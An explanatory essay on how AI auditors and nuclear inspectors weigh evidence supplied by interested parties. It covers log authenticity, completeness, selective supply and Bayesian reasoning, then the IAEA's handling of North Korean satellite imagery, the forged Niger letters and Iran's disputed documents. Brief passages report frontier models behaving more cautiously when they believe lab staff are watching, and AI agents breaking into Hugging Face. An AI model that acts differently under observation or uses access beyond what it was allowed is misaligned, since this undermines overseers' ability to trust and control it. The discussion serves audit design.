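# How AI auditors and verifiers can judge evidence supplied by others, including forged evidence

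## What supplied evidence is and the ways it can be false

Auditors of artificial intelligence (AI) companies work largely from documents that other people made. A developer might give them a log of what its model did last month, or a rival company might send a file that seems to show a broken promise. The auditors must decide how much of this evidence to believe, though they did not see the events and often cannot repeat them. Financial auditors, nuclear inspectors and investigators of chemical attacks faced the same problem long before AI developers existed, and some of them made serious mistakes.

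*Supplied evidence* is evidence that an auditor or verifier receives from someone else, such as the audited party, a competitor, a state, a victim or a whistleblower. *Independently collected evidence* is evidence the auditor or verifier gathers itself through sampling, measurement, queries or inspection. An *auditor* is an outside body that checks a company's claims and practices, usually under contract or by law. A *verifier* is a body or state that checks whether a party keeps to an agreement or rule, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

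### Who checks AI developers, and who supplies the checkers

In late 2026 the outside auditors of the largest AI developers are mostly small research organisations. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable general-purpose models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies had already signed a White House accord. Its signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator",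 according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and the developers choose their own auditors.

OpenAI's assessors can get some of the material that its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and talks with staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to also have incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and accounts of computing power. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company being audited.

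The company can also shape what an auditor learns without forging anything, by holding things back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that, under the terms Apollo Research announced, OpenAI may withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection" and selects the staff whom the assessors may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not pre-approved.

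No AI treaty yet sends inspectors to developers. If one does, its verifier would probably start by checking *declarations*, a party's formal statements of what it has or does. The verifier might be an international agency, or the member states might monitor one another. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements such as one between the United States and China on baseline safety standards, and they expect that private auditors would need government involvement to verify them.

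The suppliers differ in what they hold and in what they stand to gain from a false picture.

| Supplier | What it typically hands over | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer under audit | Logs, test results, written statements, incident reports, interviews with chosen staff | To keep selling or training a model, or to escape a penalty |
| Competitor | Accusations, traffic data from its own service, analyses of the rival's model | To slow or discredit a rival |
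| State | Intelligence reports, imagery, declarations about its own programme | To build a case against an adversary, or to hide its own violation |
| Victim | Records from the systems that an attacker broke into, witness accounts | To win compensation, or to cover its own carelessness |
| Whistleblower | Internal messages, leaked files, testimony | A grievance or a reward; sometimes a partial view that the person takes for the whole |

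A document can be true even if its supplier has a motive to mislead. Competitors and victims often hold evidence nobody else has, and a whistleblower with a grudge may be right. Auditors have incentives too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. An auditor in that position may examine a document less closely than its source warrants.

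### Authenticity, integrity and completeness

A record has *authenticity* if the person or system named as its maker made it at the time stated on it. It has *integrity* if nobody has changed it since. A set of records has *completeness* if it includes everything relevant to the question. People tend to use "genuine" for all three, but any one can be missing when the other two are present.

Suppose a developer's model has a filter that blocks answers about dangerous biology, and the developer has promised to switch it off only for short tests. A server adds a line to a log each time someone switches the filter off. In the first week of June, staff switched it off for ten minutes on Monday, forty minutes on Wednesday and nine hours on Friday, so an accurate log for that week has three lines.

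Suppose first that the server was down all week. On Sunday night, an engineer who remembers the three events types three lines in the server's format, under the server's name, with times from earlier in the week. Nobody changes the file afterwards. The file is complete and the events in it happened, but it is not authentic because the server did not write it.

If the server instead works properly, but a manager changes "nine hours" to "nine minutes" in the log before the auditor arrives, only the log's integrity has failed. The server did write the log, at the right times, and each of the three events still has its line.

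Or suppose that on Friday the engineer uses a maintenance console that bypasses the server. The log then has two lines, both written by the server and unaltered, but the auditor never learns about the nine hours.

Missing records are the hardest of these problems to notice, because an unrecorded event leaves the other entries unchanged. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure around AI systems, notes that even when log entries are linked in a chain, an unlogged action leaves no gap. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical agent, an AI system that acts through software tools, that can send email for a firm. The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four.

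International audit standards separate *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) from *completeness* (every event was recorded). The tests for the two run in opposite directions, and both need evidence from outside the books. To test occurrence, the auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for outside evidence that the event happened. To test completeness, she starts from an outside source, such as a customer's confirmation or the mail gateway, and looks for the matching entry in the books.

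A *chain of custody* is a documented account of who held an item at every moment from its collection to its analysis. It helps protect the item's integrity, and if it starts at the point of origin it also helps establish authenticity, but it doesn't show whether the supplier left anything out. *Corroboration* is support for a claim from a second source that does not derive from the first. For example, the gateway's record of an email corroborates the agent's own log entry, but a second printout of the agent's log does not.

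AI developers still have work to do on the more tractable of these properties. *Auditable Agents*, a survey and framework from April 2026, covers a range of existing approaches to recording what agents do and reports that only two offered any protection that would expose later edits. With the rest, someone could change an entry afterwards without leaving a trace for the auditor to find.

### How evidence comes to be false

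A forged record has a false origin, while an altered record is a genuine one that someone has changed. A transcript of a conversation with an AI model is plain text that anyone can type, so the transcript alone shows very little about where it came from. Alteration is often easier to detect than forgery, because an older copy may survive and the changed part has to be consistent with the rest of the record.

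In *selective supply*, every document is genuine, but the supplier chooses which ones to hand over. Suppose a dangerous model passes a safety test one time in five. A developer that runs the test ten times has an 89% chance of at least one pass, and it can give the auditor that run without disclosing the other nine. Selection can also apply to whole systems. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who establishes that a company's flagship product is well controlled but never sees a riskier internal model. The finding is correct about the product but misleads anyone who takes it for a verdict on the company.

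Handing over too much may have a similar effect. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told the science writer Jacek Krywko that giving an auditor nothing and giving them a million documents have "exactly the same effect", because the auditor gets no work done either way. That is surely an exaggeration, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* uses it to support the sensible demand that auditors need access to people who can tell them which documents matter.

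*Staging* means arranging the thing that the evidence describes. If the developer in the log example learns which week the auditor will examine, it can leave the filter on for that week. The log will then be authentic, intact and complete for its period, but misleading about the rest of the year. A model's behaviour may also shift under observation without any employee arranging it. Researchers at Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. Krywko writes that the effects were small on average, but that answers to people presented as AI laboratory employees tended to be more cautious. An auditor can therefore record such answers accurately and still have unrepresentative evidence of how the model behaves.

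Supplied evidence can also be false because of honest error, which is probably very common. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own tests of whether safety benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. They ran the tests on two models and five benchmarks and demonstrated five classes of fault in the testing software, each of which can produce an unfounded conclusion while the published figures look normal. Under their own six-point check, none of the results qualified as confirmatory. It is a small case study, and they present it as one. Still, developers and auditors both rely on this kind of software, and a regulator who received only the figures could not have spotted the faults.

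The same defect in a record can come from any of these causes. In Zhao's case, the agent may have sent the extra email outside the logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict on the email is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it. How much an audit costs also depends on whether it must detect deceit or only error. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. They think the two lowest levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are less likely to find fraud, because the auditor at those levels assumes that the company is not trying to fool anyone.

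### How far a document should move belief

How much a document should count depends on a comparison. How often would it turn up if the accusation were true, and how often would it turn up anyway? The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

odds after the document = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

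In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 developers have violated a rule. A damning internal memo comes to light for 50% of the violators. Such memos also appear for 5% of the innocent developers, because rivals forge them and engineers sometimes misdescribe their own systems. That makes 50 violators and 45 innocent developers with a memo against them, so an auditor who has a memo should put the chance of a violation at 50 in 95, or about 53%. Equivalently, a memo is 10 times as likely to appear for a violator as for an innocent developer, so it raises the odds of a violation from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9.

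If forgery is easier, or more people have a reason to try it, the memo might appear in 25% of innocent cases, which makes 225 innocent developers with a memo. The ratio then drops to 2, and the auditor's belief rises only from 10% to about 18%, even though the memo could be word for word the same in both scenarios. Shocking contents matter only if they change how often such a memo would appear in guilty or innocent cases, and a forger will naturally write something shocking.

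Suppose a second document arrives from an unconnected source and is as telling as the first was in the 5% case. The ratio of 10 applies again, the odds become 100 to 9, and belief rises from 53% to about 92%. A copy of the first memo from the same source adds nothing, because once the first exists, the copy is equally likely whether the developer is guilty or not. Many real cases fall between these two. For example, two whistleblowers who read the same memo provide little more evidence on the point at issue than one would. A similar problem arises with AI tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, gives its lowest grade on one measure of independence to a model that checks invoices drafted by its own model family. Related models presumably share some blind spots.

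Exculpatory documents should lower the auditor's belief in a violation, but the likely forger is the audited party itself. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% belief that a developer committed a violation, and 95% of innocent developers can produce a clean log. If only 5% of violators can produce one, a clean log lowers that belief to about 0.6%, which makes it very good evidence of innocence. If half of violators can, the belief falls to 5.5%. If 90% can, it falls only to 9.5%, so the log provides almost no evidence of innocence.

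A missing log is also evidence. If half of the violators can produce a clean log, the developers that supply none are 50 violators and 45 innocents, so the share of violators is again about 53%. Brundage and colleagues accordingly want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. The justification matters because some innocent developers will have lost their records or have customers' secrets in them.

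Zhao proves a stricter result without using probabilities. In Zhao's model, the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and outside record-keepers are accurate. An auditor can then refute a claim of good conduct with a complete log of permissions and one authenticated action that lacked the required permission. The audited party's own records can never prove such a claim, however many there are, because the party could have left out a violation and produced the same records. An auditor who reasons with probabilities would give those records some weight, but should still agree that good conduct is much harder to show than bad.

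Real auditors do not know these percentages, and the examples are not estimates of them. The exercise is useful because it shows what people disagree about. Two inspectors who argue over whether a memo "looks real" may actually disagree about how many people had both the ability and the motive to forge it.

### Four policies for a verifier

The best reason for a verifier to rely only on evidence it collects itself is that there is then no supplier with a motive and an opportunity to forge it. But this is expensive. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very wide uncertainty, that audits with continuous access and specialised technical checks would cost several million dollars a year, and they regard the most demanding kind as infeasible today. A verifier also cannot go back and measure what has already happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*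 (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Past events like that can only be studied through someone's records, and outside investigators of the break-in worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. A verifier that collects its own evidence can also be deceived if what it observes has been staged.

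Alternatively, a verifier can accept evidence from any source and require corroboration before it acts. People with bad motives often hold the only evidence of a violation, so a verifier that rejected all their evidence would miss many true accusations. The increase from 53% to 92% shows how much a second source can help. But the whole increase depends on the two sources being independent, which may be impossible to check when an intelligence service will not disclose where its information came from.

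A more technical approach is to make tampering detectable. This can work even when nobody trusts the supplier, because the verifier no longer has to judge anyone's character. In the last example, it would lower the share of violators who can produce a clean log. It usually needs an *external witness*, a party outside the supplier's control that stores fingerprints of records so that later changes or deletions can be detected. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a record-keeping system for AI-assisted work, explains that without one, whoever controls the storage could alter an entry and then recompute the entire chain of fingerprints to match. The paper also acknowledges that its design assumes honest recording at the moment of capture, so an entry that is false when logged stays in the record.

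Finally, lawmakers or treaty parties can punish false statements. The threat of punishment can deter falsehoods that no technical check would catch, such as a carefully chosen set of true documents under a signed assurance that nothing is missing. The signer knows that a colleague might talk or that a leak might expose the omission years later. The threat also discourages forged accusations and places little burden on honest suppliers. It works only if someone has power over the supplier. A court has that power over a company in its own country, but generally not over a foreign state or an anonymous source. Penalties also have to spare honest mistakes, or an engineer who is only fairly sure that something went wrong will have a good reason not to report it.

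## State intelligence given to nuclear inspectors: North Korea in 1992–93 and Iraq in 2003

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The United States twice gave it intelligence about a country that Washington regarded as an adversary. In 1992, the IAEA received satellite pictures of North Korea that helped its inspectors see where missing evidence might be. In 2003, it received forged letters about a sale of uranium to Iraq.

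### Declarations and the checks on them

A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons promises to accept *safeguards* on all its nuclear material. These are checks the IAEA uses to verify that the country has not diverted any of the material to weapons. The country first declares what it has in an initial report, and inspectors then keep accounts. The starting amount, plus what the country has made or imported, minus what it has used or exported, should equal what inspectors find when they visit.

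During a visit, inspectors count and weigh items and measure what is in them. Between visits, cameras record activity and seals show whether anyone has opened a store. Inspectors also take samples, which laboratories can use to identify a substance and sometimes to work out how and when someone produced it. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) describes a three-day inspection in December 2002 of a uranium store at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors counted items, checked tags, weighed material and measured its enrichment, and found no discrepancies.

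Accounts and seals protect the integrity of a known stock, but they do much less to show that a country has declared everything, because inspectors can't seal a store they don't know about. The standard agreement therefore also allows *special inspections*. If a country's information is not adequate for the Agency to do its job, it may seek access to further records and places, including undeclared ones. This provision was about twenty years old when the Agency first used it to look for undeclared material, in North Korea. Drafters of AI treaties have to decide whether their inspectors should have a similar right.

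### What the samples from Yongbyon proved

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, nearly five years late. The next month, the government declared a plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was a *reprocessing* plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and chemically separates the plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) reports that officials said they had run the plant only once, in the spring of 1990, and had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) puts the amount at less than 100 grams. The usual figure is 90 grams, and all of these amounts are too small for a bomb.

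IAEA inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. The Agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria, and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the material.

The wipes allowed the laboratories to date the work. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so its amount starts near zero and then grows. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since purification is approximately

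t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R) ≈ 20.6 × ln(1 + R) years.

The formula ignores the americium's own decay, which is very slow. In a sample from mid-1992, R would be about 0.05 if the plutonium had been purified one year earlier, 0.10 if two years and 0.16 if three. These values are calculated from the half-life, not measured by the IAEA. A plant that had run only once, in 1990, should have left traces near 0.10 everywhere. Albright reports that the IAEA's analyses instead pointed to separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

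The clock in this method restarts whenever someone purifies the same plutonium again, so three dates are evidence of three chemical operations, but not necessarily of three batches of fuel. The share of plutonium-240 gave separate evidence about the fuel. Inside a reactor, some uranium turns into plutonium-239, and some of that absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in, the larger the share of plutonium-240. Reprocessing hardly changes this share, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. If the declared plutonium and the traces in the waste came from the same rods, their shares should have matched, but they did not. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, which implied more plutonium in total.

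Hans Blix, the Agency's Director General, told the United Nations Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were like two gloves that don't match, so there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The waste implied plutonium that inspectors had not seen, and the plutonium implied waste that they had not seen.

*Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*, circulated by Pak (1995), gives North Korea's explanations for the inconsistencies. The government said that scientists had changed the composition of the waste by pouring solution from a 1975 experiment into the tank. It also claimed that the IAEA had used average figures for the fuel when it should have calculated the damaged rods separately. Neither explanation is absurd, and some American and IAEA officials told Albright that accepting North Korea's account of how the reactor had run might resolve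 a few of the inconsistencies.

They did not think this was true of the glove-box measurements, and there is a good physical reason to agree with them. Older plutonium has had more time to produce americium, so contamination from 1975 could make a sample look too old but not too young. It therefore cannot explain the traces from 1991. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its account.

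The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because a speck has the same isotope ratios and age as the kilogram it came from. Inspectors thought North Korea might have secretly reprocessed more fuel from an old Soviet-supplied research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or more rods from the newer reactor, which might have yielded several kilograms. Albright wrote that the total might be 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but he relied partly on intelligence reports. He also warned that such estimates might be too high, because nobody wanted to be the one who underestimated the stock.

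### The satellite pictures and the refused inspection

Waste was the best lead on how much plutonium North Korea had produced. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, whereas each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The waste is harder to hide because it needs purpose-built storage.

In September 1992, North Korea let two IAEA officials visit two places at Yongbyon that the Agency suspected were connected with waste. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the Agency dropped it. At the other, the officials saw some military equipment inside a building that their hosts said had one storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed the Agency a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. According to Albright, the pictures also showed two trenches between this building and the Radiochemical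 Laboratory, which suggested pipes.

A second set of pictures showed an outdoor site with the layout of a waste store. IAEA records that Blix compared it with a site at Tuwaitha that his inspectors already knew. Later pictures showed the North Korean site covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs, and the road to it gone. Blix attributed the information only to "a third party", but Fischer names the United States as the source.

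The pictures could not show what was in the basement. North Korea said that both sites were military, and it objected to any use of another state's intelligence. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the Agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on whether the declaration was complete, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. The Agency therefore had reason to look for hidden waste even without the American pictures.

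On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection, asking for historical records, an explanation of the inconsistencies, and access to both sites to take samples. North Korea sent its atomic energy minister to Vienna for talks, which did not resolve the matter. Later that month the Agency's executive body, the Board of Governors, met in closed session to look at the pictures and the detailed results. On 25 February the Board, without a vote, called on North Korea to open the sites. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty and later called the pictures forgeries.

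On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance because the government had refused access, and found that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It did not conclude that North Korea had a secret bomb programme, nor did it estimate the amount of plutonium. Leaving out an estimate seems right, since a refusal makes concealment more likely but gives no information about quantity. North Korea gave an innocent reason for refusing, that the military sites protected the nuclear complex, but it did not take up the IAEA's offer to discuss ways of limiting what inspectors would see.

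The IAEA had another opportunity in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. It wanted a few hundred rods from known positions, because their irradiation would show whether the original fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea unloaded the rods quickly and offered samples from the storage pond instead. The inspectors refused. The rods in the pond would have been genuine, but nobody could say which part of the reactor each one had come from, so the inspectors could not have used them to determine whether the fuel was original.

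North Korea's 2008 plutonium declaration did not settle what happened before 1992, because the total also covered later production. NTI's *North Korea Declares 31 Kilograms of Plutonium* reported that the country declared 30.8 kilograms of separated plutonium, when observers had expected about 40. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a September 2022 IAEA report as saying that the Agency had had no access to Yongbyon since April 2009.

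### The letters about uranium from Niger

The second case concerned *yellowcake*, a concentrate made from uranium ore. In September 2002 the British government said in a published dossier that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. According to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*, the IAEA asked for the evidence soon afterwards and pleaded for it for months.

The American government had copies of the letters by October, because a journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama* had given them to the US embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. These details come from a CIA chronology attached to the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's office for nuclear verification in Iraq, asked the Americans again on 6 January 2003.

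Baute received the letters partly by accident. Around 4 February the CIA sent copies to American diplomats in Vienna and New York, with a note that they could pass on "the information". The diplomats took this as permission to pass on the documents themselves. If they had read the note more narrowly, Baute might have received only a summary, with much less to check.

There were about half a dozen letters and other communications, many on the letterheads of Niger's government. The inspectors and the journalists who spoke to them described these checks:

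- **Signatures.** One letter carried the supposed signature of Niger's president. Sources told CNN (2003) that it looked "childlike" and was clearly not his. Inspectors also questioned an Iraqi diplomat, al-Zahawie, whose signature appeared on one of the documents. As Time reports, they took a copy of his real signature for comparison.
- **Office-holders.** A letter dated 10 October 2000 carried the name of Allele Habibou as foreign minister. He had left that office long before. CNN's sources said 14 years before, while The Independent, apparently describing the same letter, gave 11.
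- **Letterheads and dates.** The paper of this letter came from a military government of the 1980s, which does not fit a date in 2000. The Independent found other confused dates and mixed-up letterheads in the set.
- **Genuine correspondence.** The IAEA obtained letters that various parts of Niger's government had really sent, and compared their form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect documents.

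The Agency also asked both governments about the alleged deal, and both denied it. The denials are weak evidence, since guilty governments would have denied it too. Iraq's explanation was more useful because parts of it could be checked. Iraq said that one of its officials had visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999, and it thought this trip had led to the reports.

Accounts of how long this took differ because they describe different stages. A reporter recalls in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute needed only hours and a few Google searches to see that the letters were fakes. The interviews, the comparison with real correspondence and the discussions with outside experts took longer, and the Agency gave the Americans its analysis on 3 March, about four weeks after it received the letters. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the Security Council that the documents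 were "in fact not authentic" (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

The forger's carelessness made the forgery easier to detect. An IAEA official quoted in The New Yorker's *Who Lied to Whom?* (2003) said that somebody had taken old letterheads and signatures and "cut and pasted" them. If the forger had used current letterheads and an up-to-date list of ministers, the internet searches would not have exposed the forgery. The comparison with real correspondence might still have exposed it.

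The official did not know who had made the letters. As the IAEA noted in April 2003, the conclusion that they were forged did not simply mean that Iraq had never looked for uranium abroad. There was a little separate evidence that it had. In March 2002 the CIA had circulated the account of a former senior official in Niger, who thought that an Iraqi delegation had been interested in discussing yellowcake in 1999. The same report contained a denial that Niger had signed any sales contract with a "rogue state". The CIA also noted that its informants knew their remarks could reach Washington and might have wanted to influence as well as inform.

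### How one set of letters became several reports

The CIA's operations directorate first reported the alleged sale in October 2001, based on information from a foreign intelligence service. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the directorate sent out a second, more detailed report on 5 February 2002. The CIA later concluded that this second report was based on the letters from Rome. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* reports that the directorate vouched for the source as credible, and that on 12 February the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iraq was "probably" searching abroad for uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney read this the same day and asked what the CIA thought. Two days later the CIA answered that the information about a contract came "exclusively" from one foreign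 service and lacked crucial details.

This was a good answer, but the claim kept reappearing. The joint assessment that American intelligence agencies published in October 2002 included it, and said a deal for up to 500 tons was still under discussion in early 2001. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) quotes a dissent in the same assessment, in which the State Department's intelligence bureau called claims that Iraq was pursuing uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The CIA later said that the assessment was meant to include everything the agencies had on Iraq's nuclear programme, and that its main judgement did not depend on Niger. The CIA wrote this for Congress in April 2003, after the forgery had become public, when it had an obvious interest in making the letters seem unimportant.

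Other reports seemed to support the claim. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and that French officials believed it. That month, two sources told US naval investigators in Marseille that uranium for Iraq was sitting in barrels at a port in Benin. The British government said it had its own corroborating evidence.

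None of this gave the CIA independent support that it could check. After the IAEA exposed the letters as forgeries, Baute told American diplomats that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents. An American official visited the warehouses in Benin in February 2003 and found cotton. The British evidence may have been independent, but the CIA complained that Britain had not shared it.

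As with the copied memo in the earlier example, three reports based on the same letters deserve no more weight than one, and all three lose their value if the letters turn out to be false. With that example's numbers, an analyst should put the probability of the sale at about 53%, but one who treated the reports as independent would put it above 99%. This error is hard to avoid because intelligence services hide their sources even from each other, so an analyst in Washington could see that French intelligence agreed but not why.

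Another problem was that few people had looked at the letters. The State Department's intelligence bureau had doubts about them in October 2002 and offered copies to the CIA, which did not press for them. In January 2003 the bureau warned that the letters were probably forgeries, and a CIA officer discovered only then that the CIA had no copy. A translation arrived on 7 February, but it did not show the errors of format and grammar in the originals. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that a Senate committee faulted the CIA for failing to obtain and examine the letters much earlier.

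The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger spread faster than the doubts about it. In a December 2002 fact sheet, the State Department accused Iraq of hiding these efforts. The CIA had recommended leaving Niger out, but its advice came too late. In a paper of 17 January 2003, the CIA called the reporting "fragmentary" and, in the same sentence, treated it as another sign that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In his State of the Union address that month, President George W. Bush cited British intelligence for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

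When American officials gave the letters to the IAEA, they said that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about specific claims, according to the briefing quoted in CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The same paper, written four days after ElBaradei's statement, did not dispute his finding.

### Useful pictures and forged letters

The United States supplied the material in both cases and had a motive to make the accused country look bad. Inspectors would have been wrong about Niger if they had trusted American intelligence, and would have lost the best lead on North Korea's waste if they had rejected it.

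The United States knew where the pictures came from because its own satellites had taken them, even if it did not tell the IAEA everything about them. The letters had passed through an unnamed seller and a journalist, and the United States could not say who had written them, so even honest officials could not vouch for their authenticity.

The inspectors' existing knowledge also helped them. In North Korea, their own samples implied that there was waste somewhere, and the pictures suggested where to look. In Iraq, they had years of experience with the country's nuclear programme. Jacques, a speaker in a training series from PNNL, an American national laboratory, says that the key to judging information from member states is "the coherent picture", and that deep knowledge was the Agency's great strength in 2002.

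I think this advice is sound but incomplete. American analysts also had a coherent picture. They believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme, and weak reports about Niger seemed credible partly because they fitted that belief. A coherent picture is a safer guide when it rests on measurements that the accused and the accuser could not both have got wrong, and when someone still examines the document itself.

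In both cases the IAEA also looked for a test that could have shown its supplier's evidence to be wrong. It compared the Niger letters with real correspondence from Niger, and they did not match. Drilling at the two Korean sites might have found clean soil and an empty basement, but North Korea never allowed it. The pictures were never fully confirmed, but they persuaded the Board, and Fischer thought they had set a useful precedent for the Agency's access to national intelligence. The Agency later used intelligence from member states in its investigation of Iran, which disputed the authenticity of the documents.

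## The disputed documents on Iran's nuclear programme

The IAEA exposed the Niger letters as forgeries in about four weeks. Since 2005 it has known of a much larger set of documents about Iran, which describe work on a nuclear warhead, mostly in 2002 and 2003. Iran says these documents are forgeries. The IAEA has never ruled publicly on whether they are authentic.

### The "alleged studies"

The IAEA learned of the documents, which it calls the *alleged studies documentation*, from a member state that it does not name. Common Dreams (2008) reported that American intelligence had acquired them in 2004 from an unknown source, mostly as electronic files said to come from an Iranian researcher's stolen laptop. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), they total over a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings.

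The documents described three projects. The first was a process for making "green salt", a uranium compound that a country can turn into either feed for enrichment or uranium metal. The second was testing high explosives and fast detonators. In an implosion bomb, explosives around a core of uranium or plutonium must go off almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly. The third was a redesign of the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to hold a new spherical payload.

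Armies also use detonators and redesign missiles for ordinary warheads, so much depended on whether the uranium work and the missile work were connected. In May 2008 the IAEA could not demonstrate a connection to Iran. Later it saw further documents that connected the two kinds of work. Their late arrival is only weak evidence of forgery. Someone might have made them to fill the gap, but intelligence services also tend to release their most sensitive material last.

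### What Iran was allowed to see

The IAEA discussed the documents with Iran between February and May 2008. In a 117-page reply, Iran agreed that some of the names of people, places and organisations were correct, but called the allegations fabricated and concentrated on faults in the documents' form and format. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that Iran also complained that it had seen only electronic versions, and said that without copies it could not prove the documents were forged.

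The complaint was accurate about the copies. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2008) said that the Agency itself had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran says, in Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, that the Agency gave it a list of the documents but the United States refused to let the Agency hand them over.

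A supplier can have good reasons for such a refusal. A copy may identify the person who leaked it, and some pages might help another country build a weapon. A guilty state could also learn exactly what its accusers knew and fit its answers to that. But an innocent state can't examine a file's history or compare a signature if it only sees the documents on a screen. ElBaradei suggested a compromise: suppliers would release the documents that would not help anyone make a bomb, including those said to link the three projects. This seems fair, since the accusation depended most on those documents.

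The IAEA asked Iran to mark which parts of the documents were true and which were invented. It also asked for the originals of some letters and contracts involving an Iranian company called Kimia Maadan, for interviews with people named in the documents, and for visits to three workshops. Iran had not agreed by September 2008. It said some answers would expose secrets about its conventional weapons and missiles, and the Agency offered to discuss ways to protect them. The refusal is some evidence against Iran, but it is weaker because an innocent government might also refuse in order to protect such secrets.

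### How the IAEA judged credibility in 2011

In November 2011 the IAEA told its Board that the information it had collected on Iran's possible weapons work, including the alleged studies, was "overall, credible". It gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

More than ten member states had also supplied details of purchases and foreign travel, financial records, health and safety papers, and documents on how to make explosive components. The IAEA described its sources as independent. However, the Niger case showed that several governments may be repeating a single source, and the IAEA did not publish enough for an outsider to check for this. It did question the original supplier about its forensic tests and where the documents had come from. For more than a year, the CIA did not do as much with the Niger letters.

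The information was also consistent about people, organisations, dates and technical content. For example, a member state described a large explosives experiment in 2003, and the dimensions of the apparatus fitted those given to the missile engineers in the alleged studies. This agreement is impressive if the accounts came from unconnected sources, but a single forger could have used the same measurements twice.

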